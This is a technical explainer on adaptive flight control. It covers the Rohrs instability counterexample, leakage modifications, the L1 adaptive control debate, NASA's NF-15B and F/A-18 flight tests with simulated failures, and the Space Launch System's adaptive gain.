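With constant gains, the assumed plant is stable for every k1 below 0.5. The real plant is stable only if k1 is also above about −17. An engineer choosing a fixed gain would never go near that lower limit, but the adaptive controller can reach it because nothing in its law stops the gains from moving.

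Rohrs and colleagues applied the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, a constant plus an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second. The output oscillation and the gains both grew steadily until the loop became violently unstable.

### How the gains drift

The adaptation law multiplies the error by y or r and accumulates the result. When both signals contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, their product has a constant part, which moves the gain steadily in one direction. The direction depends on the phase difference between the sinusoids, because the constant part is positive if they are less than 90 degrees apart and negative if they are between 90 and 180 degrees apart.

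For this reason the proof needs the path from a gain error to the tracking error to be strictly positive real. In a stable system, this means that the path never shifts a sinusoid by 90 degrees or more. The assumed plant meets the condition. In the real plant, with the starting gains, the delay passes 90 degrees at about 4.1 radians per second and reaches 180 degrees at 16.1. (One radian per second is one cycle every 6.3 seconds.)

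Suppose that at 16.1 radians per second the error contains a sin ωt and the output y contains c sin ωt. Their product averages ac/2, so after t seconds k1 has changed by −act/2. The controller multiplies k1 by y, which adds −½ac²t sin ωt to the command. The adaptation therefore feeds the error back with a gain of ½c²t, which grows for as long as the sinusoid lasts. The plant delays this correction by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the correction adds to the error. Once the gain around this loop exceeds one, the oscillation grows on its own. Rohrs and colleagues found that this happened while k1 and k2 were still well within the range where constant gains are stable.

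The average output is correct whenever k1 + k2 = 0.5, so it gives little warning if k2 rises and k1 falls by the same amount. At the starting gains, the sinusoid raises k2 by about 0.18 per second.

Loops can also fail at frequencies where the delay is well short of 180 degrees. If some error persists, k1 may drift until it passes −17. An unmeasured disturbance is enough to cause this, and a designer who restricts the commands still can't choose the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues reported instability from a sinusoidal disturbance at 5 radians per second, where the plant's delay is only 102 degrees, and even from a constant disturbance with no command at all.

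The disturbances in those runs were only a few millionths in size, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's adaptation speed of 1. For a constant disturbance d and no command, the equations reduce to k1' = −d²/(1 − 2k1)², so the gain takes about 7,200/d² seconds to drift from −0.65 to −17. That is two hours for d = 1, but about 25 million years for d = 0.000003. The published amplitudes may be misprints, or the runs may have used much faster adaptation. Either way, the gain drifts downward without settling, because the measured error never reaches zero.

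Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the analyzed algorithms, since every real plant has unmodelled dynamics and disturbances. Georgiou and Smith supported part of this conclusion in 1997, when they proved that arbitrarily small changes to a plant, by one standard measure of distance between systems, can destabilize a conventional adaptive controller.

### Bursting and the speed of adaptation

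In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson agreed that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, but rejected the conclusion that the counterexample disqualified all of it. Strict positive realness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a plant that violates it may still be stable even though the proof no longer applies. In one of the 1982 simulations, with a command at 8 radians per second, the plant's delay was 133 degrees, well beyond what the proof allows, yet the loop settled.

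Anderson also explained how bursting happens. Without persistent excitation, the gains can drift to values that make the loop unstable. The instability excites the plant, which gives the controller the varied data it lacked, and the gains recover. Then the input becomes quiet and the gains start to drift again.

Åström gives a simple example in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*. The plant is y(t + 1) = 1.5y(t) + a + u(t), where a is a constant that the controller's model leaves out. The controller estimates the coefficient 1.5 and sets u to cancel the 1.5y(t) term and bring y to 1. With a = 0.9, the output reaches 1, but the estimate settles at 2.4. At that value, each small deviation in y reverses sign at the next step and shrinks to 0.9 times its size. With Åström's estimator settings, the steady state is unstable if a is above about 0.95, and the deviations grow until y swings widely.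 The estimator can identify the true value of 1.5 much better from these swings than from a constant output, so the estimate falls, the output settles, and the estimate begins to climb again.

Sensor noise can cause bursts too, because the adaptation law feeds the noise into the gains. Åström models this as a loop whose coefficient fluctuates randomly. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance of the error is infinite even though its average goes to zero.

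A standard precaution against these failures is to adapt much more slowly than the plant moves. At any moment the plant then behaves almost as if its gains were constant, and an engineer can analyze the slow movement of the gains separately. But Anderson warned that this option disappears when a component suddenly fails, because the controller must then adapt as fast as the plant changes. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021), what a controller does in the first 2 to 4 seconds after a failure is critical. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh note in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) that neural networks that learn in flight face the same conflict between slow and fast adaptation.

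### Stopping the drift

During the 1980s researchers changed the adaptation law so that the gains could not drift without limit. Besides projection, the main methods add a leak that pulls the gains back. Ioannou and Kokotović published the sigma modification in 1984. For a gain k that multiplies a signal w, it is

k' = −g e w − σk

where σ is a small positive number. Narendra and Annaswamy's e modification of 1987 makes the leak proportional to the size of the error:

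k' = −g e w − μ|e|k

The leak works well against the constant disturbance in the Rohrs example. With d = 1 and σ = 0.1, k1 settles near −1.05 and never approaches −17. But the error can no longer go to zero, because a gain stays away from zero only if some error keeps counteracting the leak.

The leak also relies on small gains being safe. They are safe in the Rohrs example, whose plant is stable on its own, but not for an unstable plant, such as x' = x + 2u from the start of this account or an aircraft that damage has made unstable. If the pilot holds r = 1 in the x' = x + 2u example, with g = 1 and σ = 0.1, the only possible steady state has both gains close to −0.25. The closed loop is unstable there, with a pole at about +0.5. A Lyapunov argument still shows that every signal stays bounded, but x cannot settle and keeps oscillating.

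The e-modification avoids this when the tracking error is zero, because the leak then stops. In turbulence, or when the plant cannot match its reference model, some error always remains, so the leak continues.

Projection does not worsen tracking as long as the ideal gains lie inside the bounds. In the Rohrs example, keeping k1 above −5 would allow the ideal value of −1 and leave a wide margin before −17. Choosing that bound requires some knowledge of both the unmodelled dynamics and the possible damage.

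### L1 adaptive control

The designers of L1 adaptive control wanted to keep adaptation fast while preventing the fast part of its output from reaching the actuators. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues advertised the result as "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation" in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2011).

The controller treats everything that makes the plant differ from its reference model as a single disturbance added to the command. It runs a predictor, which is a copy of the reference model that includes an estimate of this disturbance. In the version that the Naval Postgraduate School flew, the predicted output p follows

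p' = −mp + m(u + q)

where q is the estimated disturbance and m is the speed of the reference model. If the prediction differs from the measured output y, the estimate must be wrong, and the controller corrects it very quickly:

q' = −Γ(p − y)

Γ is a large number, 30,000 in the flight design, and projection keeps q within limits. The controller then subtracts the estimate from the pilot's command, but only after passing it through a low-pass filter C, which removes its fast variations:

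u = r − Cq

Unlike the MRAC law, this law does not multiply the error by another signal, so it lacks the product that made the gains diverge in the Rohrs example.

The filter has to be fast enough to cancel the disturbance before it does harm. The theorem expresses this as a condition on the L1 norm, which gives the method its name. The L1 norm of a stable linear system is the area under the absolute value of its response to a brief unit pulse, and it equals the largest factor by which the system can magnify the peak of any signal. The L1 norm of the part of the loop that the filter leaves uncorrected, multiplied by the steepest rate at which the disturbance can change with the plant's output, must be less than 1.

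For the plant x' = x + 2u and the reference model x' = −2x + 2r, the disturbance is 1.5x, so the steepness is 1.5. With a first-order filter of bandwidth k, which passes signals slower than about k radians per second, the version of the condition for measured states holds if k is above about 2.4. A direct calculation with a perfect estimate shows that the loop is stable for any k above 1, so the condition is safe but stricter than necessary.

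When the condition holds, the signals stay close to those of an ideal version of the controller that is given the exact disturbance, both during the transient and in steady state. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√Γ. This guarantee is much stronger than MRAC's eventual convergence, but the ideal version also has the filter, so it tracks fast commands imperfectly.

### The Naval Postgraduate School tests

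In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2011), Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues repeated the Rohrs example on a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot. The group included Hovakimyan and Cao, who developed L1, and Valavani, who worked on the 1982 paper. The autopilot already kept the aircraft stable. Each adaptive controller ran outside the autopilot and adjusted the turn-rate command sent to it.

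The researchers compared MRAC, MRAC with the e modification, and L1. All three used a reference model with a bandwidth of 1.5 radians per second. They tuned MRAC and L1 so that each tolerated a delay of about 0.15 seconds in simulation. L1's filter had a bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second.

To imitate unmodelled dynamics, software altered the turn rate that the adaptive controller measured. The added dynamics had a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second, about the same as the bandwidth of the aircraft with its autopilot, and were more oscillatory than those in the 1982 counterexample. They made the total phase lag reach 180 degrees at about 1.6 radians per second. This test was harsher than the original, whose extra poles were much faster than the plant.

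In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the control hardware ran with a simulated aircraft. With the added dynamics, MRAC tracked commands at 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, it oscillated in a burst that lasted about 20 seconds, and its commands to the autopilot reached 100 degrees per second in each direction. Limits inside the autopilot kept the simulated aircraft safe. Tracking recovered after one gain jumped to a new value. At 1.6 radians per second, the gains drifted and the loop became unstable.

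With the e modification, the gains stayed bounded throughout, but the aircraft barely followed the reference model, even at low frequencies. L1 was also stable throughout. It tracked precisely at 0.1 radians per second, but its tracking worsened as the frequency rose above its filter's bandwidth.

The team then imitated a flexible airframe with a very lightly damped vibration at 10 radians per second, plus a disturbance at the same frequency. MRAC recovered from the first burst of disturbance after about 10 seconds. When the identical disturbance returned, MRAC's gains began drifting at once and the loop went unstable. The aircraft was the same, but the gains had changed since the first burst, so one successful test of an adaptive controller is weak evidence that it will pass the next. L1 oscillated for about 5 seconds because the limits on its estimate were too tight, then recovered.

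The only damage test in the 2011 paper was also a simulation. The researchers locked the left aileron at −6 degrees and later freed it.

| Controller around the autopilot | Recovery after the aileron locked | After the aileron came free |
|---|---|---|
| MRAC | About 20 seconds | Gains drifted, loop unstable |
| MRAC with e modification | About 35 seconds | About 50 seconds |
| L1 | About 15 seconds | About 15 seconds |

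MRAC coped with the failure but lost control after the repair. L1 responded in much the same way to both changes. The autopilot alone also recovered from the locked aileron in about 20 seconds, so this test is stronger evidence that adaptation can do harm than that it is needed. An earlier version of *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) cites previous flights in which L1 recovered from a locked aileron or rudder when the autopilot alone would have gone unstable. The team had deliberately detuned the autopilot for those flights, according to a footnote in the 2011 paper.

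In flight, MRAC's gains diverged slowly even before the team added dynamics. With the added dynamics and a command oscillating at 1.6 radians per second, the gains drifted until the controller's commands exceeded 100 degrees per second. The e modification prevented the drift, but the aircraft failed to follow even the constant part of the command. L1 stayed stable and followed the constant part but not the oscillation. The team also flew L1 at four frequencies from 0.3 to 1.0 radians per second, and its tracking worsened smoothly as the frequency rose.

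In a final flight, the researchers let MRAC go unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds. That is within the 2 to 4 seconds usually allowed after a failure, although the aircraft was undamaged.

The flights confirm that the drift in the 1982 counterexample occurs on real hardware in turbulence. They are weaker evidence for L1, because the autopilot was already stable with the added dynamics before the team switched on any adaptive controller. L1's filter also passes only about a third of the correction at the dangerous frequency, 1.6 radians per second, so L1 had little opportunity to destabilize the plant there. On a plant that is unstable without control, a slow filter would itself be dangerous.

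### The dispute over L1

Other specialists in adaptive control questioned whether L1 was an improvement. In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) analyzed a simple plant whose states the controller could measure, treating L1 as standard MRAC with a filter at the plant's input. They found that the filter worsened the bounds on performance and robustness. They also objected to the very high adaptation speeds that L1's developers recommend. Such speeds can cause numerical instability in the computer running the control law, and they make the loop less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

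Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, made a more radical objection. The one-state plant is enough to show it. Write x' = x + 2u as x' = −2x + 2(u + 1.5x), and set the pilot's command to zero. L1 for measured states then sets

u' = −k(u + q)

where q is its estimate of 1.5x. Suppose the estimate is exact. By the plant's own equation, u + 1.5x equals (x' + 2x)/2, so the law becomes

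u' = −(k/2)(x' + 2x)

Integrating both sides gives u = −(k/2)x − k∫x dt, plus a constant. This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the oldest kinds in engineering. The designer knows its gains, k/2 and k, before the flight. The unknown 1.5 does not appear in the formula, so it did not need to be estimated.

Ortega and Panteley prove this for linear plants with any number of states, provided the controller measures every state and the designer knows how the command enters the plant. For any estimation law, L1's command equals that of a fixed PI controller plus a term caused by estimation error. With the standard estimator, this term decays to zero if the signals stay bounded. If the PI controller alone does not stabilize the plant, L1 cannot guarantee bounded signals either. Ortega and Panteley add that L1's successes in practice are unsurprising, because PI controllers are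 robust and reject constant disturbances. They also note that L1's bound on the prediction error assumes that the predictor starts in exactly the same state as the plant.

Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois published rebuttals to Ioannou's paper and to an earlier critique by Ortega and Panteley, and called the theoretical claims "plainly wrong". The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* explains that L1 differs from a PI controller in two ways: its integrator acts on the prediction error, and a filter follows the integrator. An ordinary PI controller becomes less robust as its integrator speeds up. In L1, the group argues, the filter determines the robustness, so the integrator can run as fast as the computer allows and compensate for rapid changes. The Q&A also cites flights of NASA's subscale transport aircraft as evidence for L1.

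The two sides are closer on the mathematics than this exchange suggests. L1's developers had written that their controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller", in a 2011 abstract that Ortega and Panteley quote. In *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan describe the ideal version of L1 as equivalent to a disturbance observer, an established non-adaptive design. In *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), Hovakimyan, Kharisov and Åström cover the special case in which a controller adapts only to an input disturbance. The loop is then linear, and they concede that "adaptive" may be the wrong word. The L1 controller in the 2011 flights adapted only an estimate of an input disturbance, so it was also linear apart from the limits on q. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov continued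 the argument in 2016 with published comments on the 2014 article.

The equivalence is useful for a damaged machine, whichever name is right, because engineers can analyze a fixed linear controller with ordinary methods. If damage reduces the control effectiveness of the example plant to L, the PI form of L1 keeps it stable only if k is greater than 1/L. A faster filter can therefore keep the plant stable after worse damage, but it makes the loop less tolerant of delay.

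| Filter bandwidth k | L must stay above | Delay the healthy plant tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 seconds |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 seconds |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.04 seconds |

MRAC's proof covers every positive L but allows for no delay. With L1, the designer must decide in advance how much damage to cover and how much delay to tolerate. The Illinois group lists the choice of filter as the theory's open question.

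## NASA's F-15 and F/A-18 flights with simulated failures

The Naval Postgraduate School flew its adaptive controllers on an uncrewed aircraft, but NASA flew others on two full-size fighters, whose pilots reacted to the controller's actions. In 2006 its Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. A few years later NASA compared three simpler adaptive designs on a modified F/A-18. It then used the same F/A-18 to test part of the autopilot for the Space Launch System, its rocket for the Artemis Moon missions.

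NASA simulated the failures in software, without damaging either aircraft. The software froze a working control surface or altered the signals that kept the aircraft stable, and the pilot could switch the experiment off.

### A neural network that works like MRAC

The core of the NF-15B's controller used dynamic inversion, which calculates the control surface positions that should produce a desired acceleration. If the designer's model of the aircraft is x' = Ax + Bu and the desired acceleration is a, the command is u = B⁻¹(a − Ax). For the healthy example plant, x' = x + 2u, this gives u = (a − x)/2, so x' = a, as intended. If damage cuts L to 0.25, the same command gives x' = 0.75x + 0.25a. The response to a is a quarter as strong, and the plant is unstable, because the controller is still inverting the model of a healthy aircraft.

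Reference models in pitch and roll turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired response. A conventional feedback loop then corrected the difference between that and the aircraft's actual response. The neural network was meant to handle errors too large for this loop (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

Each axis had its own small network with no hidden layers, which multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. The pitch network's seven inputs were the pitch, roll and yaw commands, the pitch error and its integral, the angle of attack and a constant. MRAC's command u = k1 x + k2 r is also a weighted sum, so the network's weights were adaptive gains. The learning rule was the e modification, which is MRAC's law with a leak proportional to the size of the error. The controller applied this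 rule 80 times a second during flight, so the network was much closer to MRAC than to a learned policy that is fixed before flight.

NASA took the architecture from work by Calise, Rysdyk and colleagues in the 1990s. A Lyapunov argument shows that, under a law with this kind of leak, the error and the weights stay bounded, provided the weighted sum can cancel most of the damage's effect. It does not show that the error goes to zero. NASA's flight reports contain no theorem for the system as flown, which had several additions to the basic law.

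One safeguard was a dead zone, which kept the neural network's weights from changing in response to errors below a threshold. The engineers set the threshold at 120% of the errors they saw when they simulated moderately aggressive manoeuvres by an undamaged aircraft. They also limited the size of each weight. Because the network ran on a single computer with no backup, a safety monitor checked its output. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues call this monitor a floating limiter in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. It let the output move slowly over a wide range, as retrimming a damaged aircraft requires, but confined fast changes to a narrow moving window. If the output stayed at the window's edge, the monitor switched the research controller off.

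Designing the controller also took more knowledge of the failures than adaptive control is supposed to require. In early tests with an asymmetric failure, dynamic inversion in yaw caused more unwanted coupling between the axes than the network could remove, so the engineers used a conventional yaw controller instead. Bomben and colleagues concede that the amount of tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

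### A sudden loss of pitch stability

The NF-15B's canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing, turned automatically with the angle of attack. Without this movement the airframe was unstable in pitch. To simulate a destabilizing failure, software multiplied the canards' response by a number below 1, and negative values turned them in the opposite direction.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the pitch loop was from instability, with and without adaptation. Because this failure weakened the loop, the gain margin here is how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate. The table converts Bosworth's gain margins from decibels to percentages.

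| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, adaptation off | Tolerable fall in gain, adaptation on | Phase margin, off | Phase margin, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown | 12° | Not yet flown |

As the failure grew, the margins shrank steadily without adaptation but stayed roughly constant with it. The difference was large at −1.5. The comparison excludes the most severe failure, in which the aircraft was barely stable, because the pilots had flown that case only with adaptation off.

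Adaptation achieved this by raising the loop's gain, which also made the loop faster. A given delay takes up more of a cycle in a faster loop, so a loop can have a good phase margin and still tolerate little delay. Bosworth's figures imply that at −1.0 the aircraft could tolerate about 0.24 seconds of extra delay without adaptation but only 0.20 with it, even though adaptation improved the phase margin. At −1.5, adaptation improved both the phase margin and the delay tolerance.

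Before each measurement, the pilot flew a series of ordinary manoeuvres to train the network, followed by a frequency sweep, in which the stick moves back and forth faster and faster. The network's weights were still changing at the end, particularly with the larger failures. When the pilot repeated the sweep at −1.5, one weight reached its limit and the loop gain rose again. The aircraft then followed its reference model better, but it had less margin at high frequencies, and a resonance was beginning to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually excite the airframe's structural vibrations.

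The learning rule did not measure the stability margin. The weights responded to tracking error, so they would react to a shrinking margin only after the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggests adding the margin to the adaptation law, or letting the reference model change so that a damaged aircraft has an easier target to follow.

### The frozen stabilator

The NF-15B's two stabilators, the movable halves of its horizontal tail, supplied most of its pitch and roll control. To simulate the other failure, software froze the left stabilator at its normal (trim) position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Moving the stick forward or back then produced half the usual pitching moment and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

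Two pilots flew the aircraft in formation with another and rated its handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, meaning satisfactory without improvement, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. NASA had challenged the team to show that adaptation could improve a failed aircraft's rating by one level.

The pilots also rated the aircraft's tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's own corrections keep an oscillation going or make it grow. For example, the pilot sees the nose rise and pushes it down, but the correction takes effect late, when the nose is already falling. If the delay is half a cycle, every correction adds to the motion it was supposed to stop. Bomben and colleagues show a recording from one of these flights in which the stick and the nose moved exactly out of phase. On the rating scale, 1 means no tendency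 and 4 means an oscillation that does not grow.

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Handling in fine tracking, off | Handling in fine tracking, on | Oscillation, off | Oscillation, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 4 | Pitch 2, roll 4 |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 5 |
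| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 2 |

Pilot A found that adaptation improved the aircraft's handling in one case and made little difference in the others. In that case, the pitch response became faster, and the unwanted roll from a pitch command fell by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. The pilot said the aircraft felt less sluggish and the coupling between pitch and roll was gone. Pilot B encountered roll oscillations in two of the three cases, and they were severe enough for Level 3 ratings.

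Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by putting the weights recorded at the end of each flight into a linear model and changing them one at a time. One weight in the pitch network fed the roll command into pitch. This reduced the pitching that followed a sideways movement of the stick, but it also distorted the roll response, which fell away sharply above 4 or 5 radians per second instead of gradually as in a normal aircraft. A larger value of one weight in the roll network would have corrected the distortion with no apparent drawback.

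That weight barely moved because of the dead zone. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed below the dead zone's threshold even while the aircraft was oscillating in roll. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to small errors in ordinary flight. A boundedness proof would not have revealed the problem, since the roll error was small throughout.

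The axis of the oscillation also depended on the task. When the pilots tracked a target through a 3 g turn, the pitch oscillation got worse with adaptation. With the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot B's rating for pitch oscillation worsened from 2 to 5, while the roll rating improved from 2 to 1.

Pilot learning also made the benefit of adaptation difficult to measure. On Pilot A's first flight with the stabilator frozen at trim and no adaptation, the pilot gave a 6 for moving into position and a 5 for holding it. On a later flight under the same conditions, both ratings improved to 3. The pilot had learned to fly with the failure, partly by unconsciously moving the stick diagonally. If the team had compared the first flight with a later one that used the network, the pilot's learning would have looked like a benefit of adaptation. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who have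 never flown with the failure.

### Three adaptive designs on the F/A-18

In 2009 NASA asked the adaptive control community for flight experiments, and one theme of the replies was simplicity. A control law with few parameters is easier to verify by testing or by computer-checked proof. NASA therefore built an adaptive controller in steps on its F/A-18, starting from a non-adaptive baseline that used dynamic inversion. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe three designs in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*.

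The simple design was ordinary MRAC with, in effect, one adaptive gain in pitch and one in roll. In simulation it handled failures that matched its assumptions well. With other failures, or when the pilot moved the stick rapidly, it could not remove the errors but kept adapting to them until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the loop became unstable.

The damped design protected against this in two ways. It adapted more slowly when the aircraft was moving fast, and a damping term restrained the growth and oscillation of the gains. The full design also estimated a changing disturbance in each axis and subtracted it, which gave it some ability to handle coupling between pitch and roll.

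All three assume a matching condition narrower than the one for the example plant. It allows damage to change how the aircraft moves without control input, but assumes that control effectiveness stays the same. It also requires any changes to be constant or slow compared with the aircraft's motion. In x' = x + 2Lu, this condition would cover a change in the coefficient of x but not a change in L.

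Two of the simulated failures fitted this condition closely. One removed 80% of the aircraft's pitch damping, its natural resistance to pitching. The other reduced the roll damping by 117%, so the air would speed up a roll instead of slowing it. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues simulated two failures that did not fit the condition. One added sideways stick movements to the pitch command, and the other froze the left stabilator.

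The pilots flew two kinds of task. In one, they followed a target aircraft about 1,000 feet ahead through a 2 g turn, brought the gunsight onto the target after it reversed direction, and held it there. In the other, they started two aircraft lengths behind the target, moved sideways until a mark on the head-up display lined up with its wingtip, and kept it there. NASA calls moving into position "gross acquisition" and holding it "fine tracking". Three pilots flew the stick coupling failure, and two flew each of the others.

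| Condition | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| No failure, 2 g turn | The simple and damped designs stayed at Level 1. The full design got a 5 for gross acquisition. |
| Pitch damping reduced, 2 g turn | All three helped in gross acquisition, with little to choose between them. Fine tracking hardly improved. |
| Roll damping reduced, formation | All three helped in gross acquisition. The full design did best overall and restored Level 1 in fine tracking. The damped design caused one severe oscillation. |
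| Sideways stick added to pitch, formation | The full design did best. In fine tracking it matched the undamaged baseline. |
| Left stabilator frozen, formation | No clear improvement. One pilot slightly preferred the simple design, and the other rated all four controllers the same in fine tracking. |

No design was best in every case. The full design gave the clearest improvement with stick coupling, a failure outside the ordinary matching condition. Its disturbance estimate could cancel the unwanted pitch command, so the pilots needed only about half as much pitch correction for a given roll input. But on the undamaged aircraft, the same estimate oscillated during aggressive manoeuvres, which altered the pilot's pitch commands unpredictably and made handling worse. The engineers had switched off the estimate's damping in pitch to learn whether the aircraft needed it.

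The severe oscillation happened with a failure that did fit the matching condition. The damped design had reached the ideal roll gain for the reduced damping. The test aircraft then drifted into the vortex from its target's wingtip, which pushed it steadily to one side. The adaptation law multiplies roll error by roll rate, and the steady push gave the error a constant bias, so each time the aircraft rolled in one direction, the product moved the gain the wrong way. The first such roll drove the gain towards zero, which brought back the effect of the failure. About two seconds later, another roll reversed the gain's sign, so the controller doubled that effect, and the pilot and aircraft began to oscillate.

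The Rohrs counterexample works by the same mechanism, but here the disturbance was another aircraft's wake. Hanson and colleagues recommend filtering out slow, steady signals before they reach the roll adaptation law. Similar filtering had already prevented such errors in pitch.

The pilots' ratings often disagreed with the tracking error, the quantity that MRAC's proof concerns. With reduced pitch damping, the damped design brought Pilot A's tracking error down to that of an undamaged aircraft, but the pilot rated it worse, giving it a 5 and the undamaged aircraft a 2. The damped design's roll gain was wandering and causing a figure-of-eight motion. With the frozen stabilator, one pilot gave the damped and full designs the same ratings, although the full design had a much smaller tracking error.

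Schaefer and colleagues put the benefit of the adaptive designs at roughly 50% by averaging the fine-tracking ratings for stick coupling and the frozen stabilator. The ratings came from very few pilots, and they showed a large benefit for stick coupling but almost no benefit for the frozen stabilator, where pilots could already do the task well with the baseline controller.

### Why the proof leaves out the pilot

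Schaefer and colleagues observe that "the pilot is also an adaptive controller". MRAC's proof doesn't account for a second adaptive controller in the loop, because it treats the pilot's command r as an outside signal that stays bounded. The result V' = −2e² holds whatever r is, so the tracking error stays bounded. But the next step, proving that the aircraft's state x is bounded, requires r to be bounded. That assumption may not hold with a real pilot, who chooses r by watching x.

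Suppose the pilot wants x at a target value T, reacts after 0.3 seconds, and sets

r = P(T − x)

where P is how strongly the pilot responds to an error. With ideal gains, the plant behaves exactly like its reference model, x' = −2x + 2r. The loop through the pilot is then stable only if P is below about 3.3. If P is higher, x and r swing about once a second and the swings grow. The tracking error stays at zero throughout, because the reference model receives the same r and swings with the plant. Every equation in the proof about e remains true while the aircraft goes out of control.

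Adaptation can push a pilot over this limit. After L fell to 0.25 in the example, the gains settled at (−2.79, 0.79) and the plant responded five times too slowly. With the aircraft this sluggish, the limit on P rises to about 14, so the pilot can respond much more strongly. Suppose the pilot settles on P = 5, which works well. The pilot's manoeuvres then supply the excitation that the controller lacked, and its gains move to their ideal values of (−6, 4). The aircraft now responds as its designer intended, but P = 5 is too strong for it, so the pilot and controller are unstable together even though each adapted sensibly.

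NASA's flights showed signs of this interaction. The diagonal stick movements that helped Pilot A on the NF-15B made pitch and roll vary together, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this could affect how the network's weights adjusted. On the F/A-18, one pilot used stick and rudder against each other while turning, which created a steady roll error that made the damped design's roll gain start to wander. When another pilot flew the same turn without rudder, the same controller produced different roll gains.

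A designer could add a model of the pilot to the aircraft model and prove the combined loop stable. The proof would hold only for pilots who behave like the model, and the two or three test pilots behaved differently from one another and from flight to flight.

Systems Technology, Inc., a control engineering company, addressed the problem with a system called the Smart Adaptive Flight Effective Cue, which changes the gain between the stick and the controller to reduce oscillation. It also changes the force the pilot feels in the stick, to warn that it is active. Without the warning, a pilot who notices only that the aircraft has become less responsive may push harder and use up the extra margin. In the example, halving each command before it reaches the controller would raise the limit on P from 3.3 to 6.6. The company used a Learjet that can imitate other aircraft to fly the system with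 an adaptive controller from earlier flight programmes. Three test pilots each flew two sorties with simulated failures.

### The Space Launch System's adaptive gain

A rocket's autopilot takes its commands from a guidance computer, so no pilot adapts alongside it. On a large rocket, it must instead handle a flexible structure and sloshing fuel, and engineers cannot fly the rocket repeatedly to correct their model. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) cites the Conestoga rocket, lost in 1995 because its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending vibrations. The autopilot kept exciting the vibration until the steering system ran out of hydraulic fluid.

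The Space Launch System has a conventional autopilot whose gains follow a schedule set before launch. The adaptive element multiplies the autopilot's output by a single number k in each axis. In simplified form,

k = F[1 + a·E − b·S]

E measures how far the rocket's response differs from a reference model. S measures rapid changes in the steering commands, such as those caused by structural vibration. The numbers a and b are positive constants, and F is a limiter followed by a smoothing filter. If the rocket responds sluggishly, E grows and k rises, but if it begins to vibrate, S grows and k falls. When E and S are both near zero, k returns to 1 and the conventional autopilot flies the rocket unaided.

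VanZwieten and colleagues trace S to the adaptive autopilots of the early 1960s, including the X-15's. But the X-15's system always searched for the highest usable gain, while the newer system changes the gain only when something is wrong.

In the early design, the limiter kept the gain multiplier k between 0.5 and 2. Engineers normally design a rocket's autopilot to remain stable if its gain halves or doubles, and these limits match that margin. A rocket that behaves as predicted is therefore stable at any constant k in this range, and engineers can check this with ordinary methods. The limits also restrict how large a failure the adaptation can compensate for. If a failure cut control effectiveness to a quarter, the loop would need four times its original gain, twice what the limiter allows.

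A control loop that is stable at every constant gain can still become unstable when the gain keeps changing, so the gain limits alone do not prove that the adaptive system is stable. According to VanZwieten and colleagues, the terms that raise the gain and return it to 1 are linked to Lyapunov theory. The term that lowers the gain departs from that theory, but the designers kept it because they considered vibration a likely way to lose a rocket. NASA analysed the whole system with an extension of describing functions, an approximate method for predicting oscillations in nonlinear loops. The rocket therefore has a hard limit on adaptation, but no single proof of stability.

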